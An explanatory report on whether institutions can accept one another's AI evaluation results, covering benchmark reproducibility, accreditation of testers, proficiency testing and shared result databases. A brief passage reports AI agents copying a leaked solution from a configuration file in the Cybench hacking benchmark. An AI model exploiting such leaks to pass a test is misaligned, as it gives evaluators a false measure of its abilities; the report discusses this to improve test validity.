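# Mutual recognition of AI evaluation results, and whether shared benchmarks reduce duplicated testing costs

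## What it means to accept another institution's AI test result

Under mutual recognition of AI evaluation results, institutions accept one another's tests of AI models, or one another's certificates, without repeating the work. An evaluation here means any test of an AI model or system whose result someone else may want to use. Developers, government institutes, universities, commercial testers and customers all run evaluations, and several of them often run the same test on the same model. The hope is that one of them could do the work for the rest. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, expects standardised evaluations to make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders, but also calls for tests to leave room for local languages, norms and uses.

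DeepSeek V4 Pro is a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek published the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer and most other people cannot. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the same questions on the model, got 90%, and reported that it had reproduced DeepSeek's result. A company considering the model for its research department can rely on these two matching scores or pay to run the questions a third time. CAISI had the same choice with only DeepSeek's score available, and it ran the test. DeepSeek faces a similar choice when it compares its model with rival models, because it can either copy existing scores for them or run the tests itself.

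DeepSeek and CAISI agreed on V4's GPQA-Diamond score but disagreed about how capable the model was overall. On DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The buyer's choice is therefore harder than it looks from the GPQA-Diamond score alone.

### What goes into a score

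GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An evaluation harness is the separate software that sends each question to the model, collects the answer and marks it. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that nominally identical evaluations can produce scores as much as 20 percentage points apart. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. After a long investigation, they concluded that the testers had used different harnesses.

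SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark in CAISI's evaluation, is more complicated than a set of multiple-choice questions. The model has to repair real faults in open-source software, which involves opening files, running code and trying again when something fails. The tools, prompts and control code that let it do this are called its scaffold. CAISI used a standard scaffold with a weighted budget of 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and V4 scored 74%. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and budget.

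When a simple program can't mark the answers to a task, evaluators often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, which can make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government testing bodies, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check such judges against human marks on a representative sample.

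The same guidance devotes considerable space to elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. Small changes in elicitation can affect scores. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese developer, CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

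None of this is routine yet. In January 2026, CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on a draft guide, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

### Four things an institution can accept

Older testing industries distinguish between recognizing another body's result and accepting it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC, in a 2004 definition reproduced by Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, define recognition as acknowledging that the result is valid. ONAC, Colombia's accreditation body, describes acceptance as using the result. The buyer in the example could easily recognize CAISI's 90% without accepting it, because it might have no use for the figure.

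*Conformity assessment* (2020), the current edition of ISO/IEC's vocabulary, also distinguishes steps that are often confused in ordinary speech. Conformity assessment is the overall process of showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Testing determines some characteristic of the product by a set procedure. A decision concludes whether the product has met the requirements, and certification is an independent body's statement that it has. Accreditation is a statement about the tester's competence. An institution that says it accepts an AI test result might therefore mean that it accepts the score, the test method, the tester's competence, or the final verdict.

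Accepting the score means believing that V4 got 90% of the GPQA-Diamond questions right when CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. A buyer who plans to use V4 through another company's servers can believe this and still not know what its own service would score, because providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out.

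A buyer can believe a test score without accepting the method behind it. It may have no doubt that V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified under CAISI's budget, but think the budget is far too small for the way its own programmers work, and so reject the score as a guide. A buyer can also approve of every detail of CAISI's method and still suspect a bug in this particular run.

An institution that trusts CAISI's competence believes that it ran past evaluations properly and will run future ones properly too. Accreditation is the formal version of this trust, and ISO and IEC tie it to "specific conformity assessment activities", so a laboratory that is good at one kind of test is not automatically accredited for others. CAISI's result on GPQA-Diamond matched DeepSeek's, which is decent evidence that CAISI had set the model up correctly, but hardly evidence of its skill at testing whether a model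 refuses dangerous biology questions.

Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, explain that under a typical mutual recognition agreement in international trade, the importing country accepts only that certain foreign bodies are competent to test products against its own rules. It keeps its safety objectives and procedures. The agreement is meant to stop exporters from paying for the same test twice, and it does so without requiring the two countries to agree on what is safe.

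Then there is the verdict. CAISI's "eight months behind" came out of a statistical model with its own assumptions. The model gives each AI system *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and takes the chance that the system solves the task to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these quantities to results from 35 AI systems on 16 benchmarks, weighting five domains equally, and then looked for the date when leading American systems had reached V4's ability. Someone could accept every score but object to the weights. In CAISI's table, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored well below it on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private (44% against 60%). A buyer who needs only mathematics could therefore rank V4 above Opus 4.6, reversing CAISI's order.

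A judgment that a model is "safe enough to sell" is even further from the scores, because someone has to decide what counts as safe enough. Neither DeepSeek's scores nor CAISI's include that decision. BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials testing, warns its customers that "a test report is not a certificate". The report gives results for individual samples, and the customer alone chose what to test and how. A judgment that a system is safe enough also has limits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding should not transfer automatically to another workflow, customer base or jurisdiction. It gives the example of an employer that uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that may need an independent evaluation only for the screening.

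### Who did the testing

DeepSeek's test of its own model is a first-party evaluation. ISO and IEC apply the label even when an outside consultant does the work, as long as the developer controls the consultant. A buyer's own test is second-party because the buyer has an interest as a user. ISO and IEC define a third party as one that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Government institutes are hard to classify because their standard's examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer protection law.

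People who write about AI usually ignore the second category and call an evaluation third-party if an organisation independent of the developer did it. Some use a looser definition. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would seem to include another department of the same company. The label has legal consequences in some places, although most rules do not require an outside evaluator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it examined provided for self-assessment and 30 for an independent third party, with some allowing either.

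### Agreement is not validity

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one institution repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different institutions run the same test. Validity, which is separate from both, is whether the result supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 programming tasks, and a model has the skill to solve half of them. By mistake, the files for 60 of the tasks contain the solution, which the model finds and copies. It passes those 60 plus half of the other 140, which makes 130 out of 200, or 65%. Three institutions run the test with these files and get 64%, 65% and 66%. The result is highly reproducible, but it overstates the model's skill by about 15 percentage points. A fourth institution using the same files would only add to the confidence in the wrong score. An institution that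 built the tasks afresh, without the mistake, would get about 50%, and its correct result would look like an error.

CAISI found that AI agents had discovered the solution to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in a configuration file that contained it by accident. A related problem is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one. CAISI was still reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that July.

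Even a clean benchmark can mislead if people draw too broad a conclusion from it. In the July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, each with a margin of 2.0 points either way. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The GPQA-Diamond scores may well be perfectly reproducible, but they are a poor reason to think the two models are equally good at software work. Even within one subject, a model's score on one set of questions is a weaker guide than people may want to how it would do on other questions of the same kind. NIST has tried out statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in such scores, using 22 models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond.

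### Three kinds of repeated work

Complaints about duplicated testing may refer to quite different activities, one of which is building the same test twice. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI rewrote it to run in Inspect, a widely used evaluation harness. For FrontierScience, a benchmark of hard science problems, CAISI avoided this work by using an existing Inspect version. Besides taking work, rebuilding a test carries a risk that the new version could differ from the old one in ways that change the scores.

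Two institutions also duplicate testing costs when each pays to run the same benchmark on the same model, because neither knows about the other's run or neither can use it. Institutions that work together could divide the runs between them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart issued a joint report on a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, although a joint report does not necessarily mean that they ran each test only once.

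Evaluators sometimes repeat a test deliberately to check a result. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond on V4 to rule out errors in its own setup. It also reproduced two of the developer's scores for GLM-5.2, partly to check that the compressed version it was using had not lost much ability. The International Network recommends such comparisons and tells evaluators to investigate any substantial discrepancy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own and tested whether the gap for each model was larger than chance would explain. It used runs it had already stored, so runs that might have seemed redundant served as checks. An estimate that treats every repeat run as waste will include these checks.

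### Three positions

One approach is to accredit testers so that others can rely on their findings. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes a related case for independent certification. It argues that developers cannot earn trust by vouching for themselves and that evaluators without a conflict of interest should produce standardised, comparable results. A second approach is to share benchmarks and records of results. A project described by IBM Research does this with a common format and a public database, so that people can reuse expensive evaluations and see how they were run. A third is to repeat the tests independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach, arguing that taking part in someone else's evaluation gives no authority over it and that independence requires the ability to run and repeat tests oneself.

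The three positions can be combined, and much of the disagreement between them is about facts. One such fact is whether different institutions get the same score when they run the same test on the same model. If they do not, the gap may come from settings that a common standard could fix, or from judgements on which competent people will continue to differ. A shared benchmark saves work only while its scores are useful to a buyer or a regulator, and they may not stay useful once every developer has seen the benchmark. Accreditation helps only if governments and customers accept the same testers. All three positions also depend on how much the repeated work costs, and on how much of it is checking that somebody would want to pay for anyway.

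## The case for accrediting the testers

A buyer that wants to rely on CAISI's future tests, and not only on its 90% result for DeepSeek V4, has to find out whether CAISI tests models properly. The buyer could ask about the evaluators' training, read their procedures and check records of past runs. It would then have to repeat this for every other tester whose results it might want, while other buyers made the same checks. In principle, accreditation replaces these separate checks with one thorough examination of each tester by a specialist body, whose conclusion everyone else can use.

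Supporters can point to an existing system that covers more than 70,000 testing and calibration laboratories, according to *Global ACI*, a page from BIPM, the intergovernmental organisation for measurement standards. AI testers could join this system instead of building a new one.

### From a laboratory to a foreign customer

A laboratory seeking accreditation first chooses an accreditation body and lists the tests and methods it wants covered. It has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors then examine its management and its ability to do the listed tests. *Testing Laboratory Accreditation FAQs*, from the American accreditation body IAS, says they check staff, methods, equipment and the validity of results, among other things.

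Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and Korea's national body, KOLAS, set up its schemes to meet it. According to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*, customers can get accredited reports from a laboratory KOLAS has accredited, but only "within the accredited scope".

A customer should read a laboratory's scope of accreditation first. A2LA, another American accreditation body, issued the eight-page *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) to a laboratory near Barcelona, whose accreditation expires in June 2028. The document pairs each test with a named method. For bulk current injection, which checks whether interference in a car's wiring upsets its electronics, the method is ISO 11452-4. One entry lists a 2004 edition of a method separately from the method itself. A scope for AI written in this way would have to name a benchmark and a way of running it, because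 "AI testing" would be far too vague.

An accreditation certificate can easily mislead readers who don't see its scope. The Łukasiewicz Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in Katowice has an accredited testing laboratory, but the Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Accreditation Certificate of Testing Laboratory* (2025) leaves the list of accredited activities to a separate document. A customer can't tell from the institute's name and the certificate alone whether the laboratory is accredited to test any AI.

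Accreditation bodies also check one another. Kwon's *Kukpyowon Begins Evaluation for International Validity Certification of Domestic Test Reports* describes one of the regular evaluations that KOLAS, a Korean accreditation body, must undergo. The result could affect the standing of reports from 964 accredited Korean institutions, which 104 countries recognized. The regional groups that organise these evaluations undergo them too. For example, other accreditors evaluate the European group every four years, according to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*.

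Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement. Each signatory then trusts accreditation by any other as much as its own, so a product tested by an accredited laboratory in one country should not need another test in the next. A single arrangement also takes much less negotiation than a separate agreement between each pair of bodies. The worldwide association had 126 accreditation bodies as full members in January 2026, which would have required 126 × 125 / 2 = 7,875 separate agreements.

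### One arrangement since 2026

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the worldwide arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the one for certification bodies. They agreed in 2019 to form a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over on 1 January 2026. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (Global ACI, 2026), a letter to regulators, promises that recognition of existing results will continue without interruption. Laboratories can use the old ILAC and IAF marks until about 2029. Members have moved across gradually, and Germany's accreditation body joined only in September 2026 (Global ACI, 2026).

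The new arrangement has eleven scopes. Seven cover testing, calibration and medical laboratories, inspection bodies, and the bodies that certify products, people or management systems. The other four cover organisations that run proficiency tests, produce reference materials, validate and verify claims, or keep biobanks. An accreditation body signs up for each scope separately. The Czech body signed for testing in November 2000 but for proficiency-test providers only in May 2019, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026).

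None of the eleven scopes is for AI, but AI testers probably don't need one. A laboratory that runs benchmarks on models is a testing laboratory, so any accreditation body that has signed the existing arrangement for testing could accredit it. Perhaps the best practical argument for accreditation is that governments would not have to negotiate a new AI treaty before Australia could recognize a Korean test report.

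Still, the signatories are accreditation bodies, not the ministries or companies that buy models. In its letter, Global ACI asks regulators to require in their rules that results come from a body with recognized accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator can ignore the request or set its own rules about foreign testers, as the EU does in its AI Act.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 would demand of an AI tester

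The standard lets a laboratory use a published method or its own, but the laboratory has to validate its own methods by showing that they are fit for their intended use. For a programming benchmark, this would include checking that correct repairs pass, that wrong ones fail, and that the model can't find the solution in a file. Validation would not determine how many tokens a model should get, so two laboratories could validate different budgets, obtain accreditation for both, and report different scores for the same model.

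Laboratories also have to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. When they turn a measurement into a verdict, they need a decision rule that says how the uncertainty counts. Suppose a customer wants a model that scores at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, with a margin of 2.0 points either way. If *s* is the score, *U* the margin and *L* the limit, a simple rule passes the model when

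s ≥ L,

and GLM-5.2 passes, because 91.4 is more than 90. A more cautious rule passes it only when

s − U ≥ L,

and GLM-5.2 does not pass, because 91.4 − 2.0 = 89.4. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory has to agree on the rule with the customer and state it in the report. A second institution can then see whether a "pass" is one that it would have given.

Traceability is harder to establish for AI tests. A laboratory can link its scales to the international definition of the kilogram through a series of calibrations, but there is no such series for the percentage of questions a model gets right. Where no physical unit applies, ISO/IEC 17025 allows a link to another suitable reference, such as an agreed method. For an AI test, that would presumably mean identifying the exact version of the model, the questions and the harness, so that someone else could confirm they were testing the same thing.

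The requirements for records and corrections would probably improve AI testing most. An accredited laboratory has to keep enough technical records for someone to trace a result back to the work behind it. It also has to address faulty work, which can mean telling customers and withdrawing the result, and clearly document any report it reissues. If a task's solution leaks, as one did in Cybench, every earlier score on that task is in doubt, and an accredited laboratory would have to work out which of its reports were affected. AI evaluators who publish a score in a blog post have no such duty, although some do so anyway.

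ISO/IEC 17025's impartiality requirements allow a laboratory to belong to the company whose products it tests, but the laboratory must identify and manage pressures that could bias its work. Kwon, for example, mentions Samsung Electronics' Global CS Center among the accredited Korean institutions. An AI developer could therefore seek accreditation for its own evaluation team. The team's reports would still be first-party evaluations, so they would only partly reassure a buyer who is worried about the developer's motives.

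### How proficiency tests work

Most of these requirements concern how a laboratory works, but a proficiency test checks its results. A provider, which may be accredited under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sends the same item or samples from the same batch to several laboratories. Each laboratory tests what it receives and returns a result. The provider compares the results with a reference value or with one another and tells the laboratories how they did. A laboratory whose result differs widely from the reference value or the other results has to look for the cause.

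Accreditation bodies make rules about these exercises. A2LA revised its general requirements document for proficiency testing in 2026. KOLAS takes part in rounds hosted by APAC, the Asia-Pacific group of accreditation bodies. Where no provider offers a suitable round, laboratories can arrange a comparison between themselves.

Parts of this would be easier with AI models than with samples of blood or steel. A provider can copy an open-weight model such as V4 exactly, so every laboratory would receive an identical item that could not degrade in transit. Models available only through a company's servers are harder, because the company would have to keep one version unchanged until the last laboratory had finished.

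The provider would also have to decide how much to prescribe. If it fixes the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget, it tests whether the laboratories can follow instructions. If it leaves these choices open, it also tests their skill at elicitation, but a low score may then come from a defensible choice of budget rather than a mistake. A sensible programme would probably run both kinds of round.

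### What exists for AI

The main international document, *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025), explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers first identify a system's risks, then choose tests to suit them. The document covers checks on training data, tests of the model itself, test case design, and measures of test coverage.

ETRI, the Korean research institute that first proposed the document, expects laboratories to use it in official testing and international conformity assessment. ETRI also calls it a general standard on which later ones will build, which is the more useful description for a laboratory that wants accreditation now. An accreditation scope like the one A2LA gave the laboratory near Barcelona needs particular methods. The document's 34 pages cover how to choose and organise tests, so the laboratory would have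 to work out most of those methods itself.

The rest of the series is less advanced:

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Draft technical specification in spring 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | In development, with a target of December 2027 |
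| 8 | Quality of generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text | In development in June 2026 |
| 10 and 11 | Ontology and AI benchmarks | Planned |

Part 8 matters most for language models. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* describes a document that will cover safety as well as quality and explain how to analyse and interpret results. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks and is helping to write Part 8, says it will also cover what makes a benchmark useful. According to Indiplomacy (2026), Singapore promoted the project at an April 2026 meeting of the responsible committee, attended by representatives of more than 35 countries.

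Laboratories don't have to wait for this series. The Standardization Administration of China's *Testing and evaluation for metrics and methods* (2025) is a national standard for large models, with metrics for how well the models understand and generate content. In principle, an accreditation body could include it in a laboratory's scope of accreditation.

At least one accreditation body already accredits a laboratory under a standard for testing AI models. In late 2024 KOLAS extended the accreditation of a research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan to cover ISO/IEC TS 4213. Asia Economy's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* calls the institute the first in south-eastern Korea to issue accredited reports under international AI standards, which suggests that laboratories elsewhere in Korea may have done so earlier. The institute's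 accreditation covers 22 standards, most of them about software, data quality and functional safety.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 deals with the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier might label a scan as showing a tumour or not, and the laboratory would count how often the label is right. The Busan institute can therefore issue accredited reports on one kind of AI model. But the standard does not cover the evaluations that companies and government institutes are now repeating, which test whether a language model can repair software over several hours or would help someone make a weapon. No laboratory seems to be accredited for those evaluations yet.

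Several announcements about AI certification concern ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The standard does not assess how well an individual product performs, as Lagonsin (2026) points out in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*. Suprema, which makes fingerprint and face readers, got its certificate after an audit of policies, responsibilities and risk controls. In Britain, the national accreditation body UKAS has accredited the standards company BSI to issue such certificates. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI has also launched an assurance scheme for the performance of language models, but its accreditation for management systems does not automatically extend to that scheme.

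Other laboratories test AI, but each tests only one kind. The French company CLR Labs has ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation to test how accurately systems recognize faces and whether someone can fool them with a fake face or fingerprint. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* lists the standards in the accreditation's scope, all of which concern biometrics. NVIDIA's Halos laboratory examines the safety of robots and other physical systems. The American accreditor ANAB (2026) accredited it as an inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020, a different standard with a different scope in the recognition arrangement.

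The label "AI-enabled" can also refer to the tester's tools. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CREST, an industry body for security testers, admitted its first ten providers to an AI-enabled accreditation in September 2026. These firms use AI to look for weaknesses in their customers' computer systems, so their accreditation is not evidence that they can evaluate a model.

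### The objection that AI testing is not ready

Critics of accreditation can accept this account of the system and still object that it needs settled test methods. An assessor visiting a laboratory near Barcelona can compare its work with a published method for injecting current into a cable, but one visiting an AI evaluator may find a scaffold that the staff rewrote last month.

For some AI tests, people don't agree on what a correct result would be. According to ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), the main challenge in testing AI is determining what the system should have produced. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have known answers. But in a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous help to a novice, competent judges could disagree about the same conversation.

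Guidance is also very recent, as the International Network completed its first best-practice document only in July 2026. At the Seoul meeting that marked its completion, members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Tests can also go out of date quickly. A laboratory granted a two-year accreditation scope for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have spent part of that period accredited for a benchmark that OpenAI no longer recommended.

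Assessors also have little to check a laboratory's results against. In other fields, a laboratory can buy a reference material, a sample with a certified value, and see whether its own equipment gives that value. AI evaluators have no established equivalent, although an open-weight model with a carefully agreed score on a fixed set of questions could serve as one. They also have no regular proficiency tests. Without either, an assessor can confirm that a laboratory keeps good records and follows its own procedures, but has much less evidence about whether its scores are right.

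Accreditation could then make weak results look strong. If the three institutions in the earlier example of leaked solutions had been accredited, their inflated score would have been even harder to challenge. A good assessor might have found the mistake by asking how they validated the task files, but that requires assessors who understand AI evaluations, and people with that experience must be scarce because the field is so new.

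### The reply from cybersecurity

Accreditation bodies already accredit cybersecurity laboratories, which have some of the same problems. Security testers often report a pass or a fail instead of a measurement, their tools change constantly, and much depends on expert judgement. Acucert in India, for example, has ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation to test products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, according to a press release carried by ThePrint.

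*A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) describes one such laboratory, TELIGENCIA Labs in Tunis. It is accredited by Tunisia's national body, which had signed the ILAC arrangement. The laboratory gives each of its methods an identifier and keeps a controlled list of the computers it uses. For every test, it stores the raw output, each tool's version and configuration, the product's identity and the decision rule. It also keeps a file of digital fingerprints, called hashes, so that an auditor can check that nobody has altered the evidence. When a method changes, the amount of new validation depends on the size of the change.

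AI evaluators could copy nearly all of this. They would store the harness version, prompts, scaffold, token budget, the version of any LLM judge, and the instance-level records. A laboratory that changed its scaffold would then need new validation only in proportion to the change, which is a good answer to the complaint that AI tools change too fast.

The case study also reports qualitative verdicts from the laboratory's assessment of a product against a European security standard, 41 of whose provisions applied. In the first draft, 40 verdicts were "inconclusive" and one was a fail. After reviewers asked for better evidence and applied explicit decision rules, there were 38 passes, one fail and two inconclusive verdicts, so the inconclusive share fell from 98% to 5%. The one fail was new. The review found that someone had treated a mandatory requirement as if the manufacturer could opt out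 of it.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the laboratory itself is one of the institutions behind the study and the data come from a single project. They do show that the reviewers could reach definite verdicts on a qualitative test, but not that a second laboratory would have passed the same 38 provisions.

The same study reveals a gap in how the laboratory compared itself with others. Its procedure relied on the normalised error, which divides the difference between two laboratories' values by their combined uncertainty and therefore makes little sense for pass/fail results. The laboratory had compared pass/fail verdicts with another laboratory once, but assessors recorded a minor finding because it had no plan for further comparisons or proficiency tests. Accreditation is evidently possible without regular proficiency tests, so it only partly reassures a foreign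 institution that is deciding whether to skip its own test and wants to know whether the laboratory's results agree with those of others.

The cybersecurity laboratory also had an advantage that most AI evaluators lack. Before it began, a European standards body had published a list of requirements and a specification for assessing them. Accreditors also had guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on how to interpret ISO/IEC 17025 for security evaluations. Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 may one day provide similar requirements and assessment methods for language models, and the International Network's guidance could be a starting point for interpreting ISO/IEC 17025 for AI evaluations.

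The objection is therefore strongest against accrediting laboratories for red teaming or open-ended tests of agents. It is much weaker against a narrow scope, such as running GPQA-Diamond with a named harness on open-weight models that the laboratory hosts itself. The answers are known, the uncertainty can be calculated, and a provider could run a proficiency test by sending every laboratory the same files. An accreditation body could probably begin with this kind of scope without waiting for Part 8. The savings would be modest at first, since a multiple-choice benchmark takes less work to repeat than a long test of an agent.

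## The case for shared benchmarks and shared records of results

Accreditation gives a buyer a reason to trust the tester. Supporters of shared records think the buyer could often check the result directly instead. Suppose DeepSeek had published its GPQA-Diamond score for V4 with every question it sent, every answer the model returned, the settings, and the marking code. A buyer could then mark the answers again on a laptop, without running the model or knowing anything about DeepSeek's procedures.

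The buyer wouldn't even have to check everything. If the tester marked a share *f* of the answers wrongly and the buyer rereads *n* answers picked at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10% of the marks are wrong, rereading 20 answers finds an error 88% of the time.

A full record, unlike an average, also lets readers run analyses that the tester never planned. A chemicals company could calculate V4's score on the chemistry questions alone. If a task's solution turns out to have leaked, as happened with Cybench, any reader can drop that task and recalculate the score, even if the tester never issues a correction.

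Shared records protect against honest mistakes much better than against fraud, so the claim that results become reusable "whoever the tester is" is weaker when the tester may be dishonest. A developer could publish a stronger model's answers under V4's name, and regrading those answers would not expose the substitution. If the model is open-weight, the buyer can rerun a few questions to check the answers. This check is less reliable when the developer runs the only servers that offer the model.

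### What a common specification has to fix

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give the figures for the LLaMA dispute that Hugging Face investigated. The 65-billion-parameter version of the model had scored 63.7 on MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another. Two scores are comparable only if the testers made the same choices, or if a reader can see where the choices differed. A common specification would have to cover at least ten of them:

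| Choice | What can happen if testers choose differently |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and items | They ask different questions under the same benchmark name |
| Prompt template | One model gets clearer instructions than the other |
| Examples shown | One model sees solved examples before it starts and the other sees none |
| Model version | "GPT-4" refers to two different releases |
| Serving platform | One provider compresses the model or limits how much text it can read |
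| Sampling settings | One model's answers vary more from run to run |
| Token limits | One model has to stop before it finishes its reasoning |
| Tools | One model can look up the answers online |
| Scoring code | One program rejects a correct answer because of its format |
| Number of runs | One tester reports an average and the other reports the best of several attempts |

The number of runs can have a huge effect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. A tester who averages over attempts should report about 30%. Another common rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. With five attempts, the expected score is

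1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%.

Both testers could call their figure the model's success rate. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to document both the metric and how they combined the attempts.

Scoring code can produce a similar gap from a single run. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. A program adds up the model's prediction errors into a total loss *L*, divides by the length of the text, and raises *e* to that power. Some programs measure length in tokens and others in words. For the model Llama-2-7B on the same text, Batzner and colleagues obtained

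e^(L / tokens) = 5.47 and e^(L / words) = 8.79.

For another model, OPT-6.7B, the two figures were 10.86 and 12.29, so no fixed conversion would work for both models. Researchers often use perplexity to judge how much compression damages a model. Someone who compared a per-token figure from before compression with a per-word figure from after it could mistake a difference in calculation for an effect of compression.

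A specification can let some of the ten choices vary between tests. The International Network wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but lets them vary prompts and settings when they are trying to measure each model's best performance. CAISI, for example, used Z.ai's own prompt when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Readers can still use such a score if the record includes the prompt.

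### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

Every Eval Ever is a standard format for evaluation results, with a public database that anyone can add to. Each record describes one run of one model, in five blocks. About 150 researchers commented on the format during its design. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

The source block records who produced the result and how it reached the database. It shows whether contributors copied a score from a paper or leaderboard or ran the evaluation themselves. It also distinguishes a developer's test of its own model from an independent test. V4's two matching GPQA-Diamond scores would appear as one first-party and one third-party result.

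The model block gives the model's name in a standard form. It also lists the online service the tester used to reach the model, or the software that ran it locally. Buyers can check whether the tester's setup matches the service they plan to use.

Temperature, the number of samples and similar settings go in the configuration block. If a contributor doesn't know the temperature, the record shows it as missing rather than giving a default value, which could easily be wrong.

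The results block has one entry for each metric, with its range, any margin of error, and whether high or low values are good. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test that measures the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt.

The last block, instance-level data, is an optional separate file with the prompt, output, reference answer and score for each test item. For agents, it can also include every tool call. Each item can have a code calculated from its question and reference answer, so researchers can match items across sources that number them differently. A buyer needs this file for the checks described at the start of this section.

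Few testers would retype their results into a new format, so the project supplies converters for three popular harnesses: HELM from Stanford University, lm-eval-harness from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute.

HELM stores each run in several files. The converter reads the settings from one, the prompts and answers from another, and the item scores from a third. If the optional summary statistics file is missing, the converted record may have no overall score.

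The lm-eval-harness converter makes a separate record for each task and includes individual answers only if the tester saved them and asks the converter to include them. When an answer has no numeric score, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong, so anyone reanalysing these files could mistake a missing score for an error by the model.

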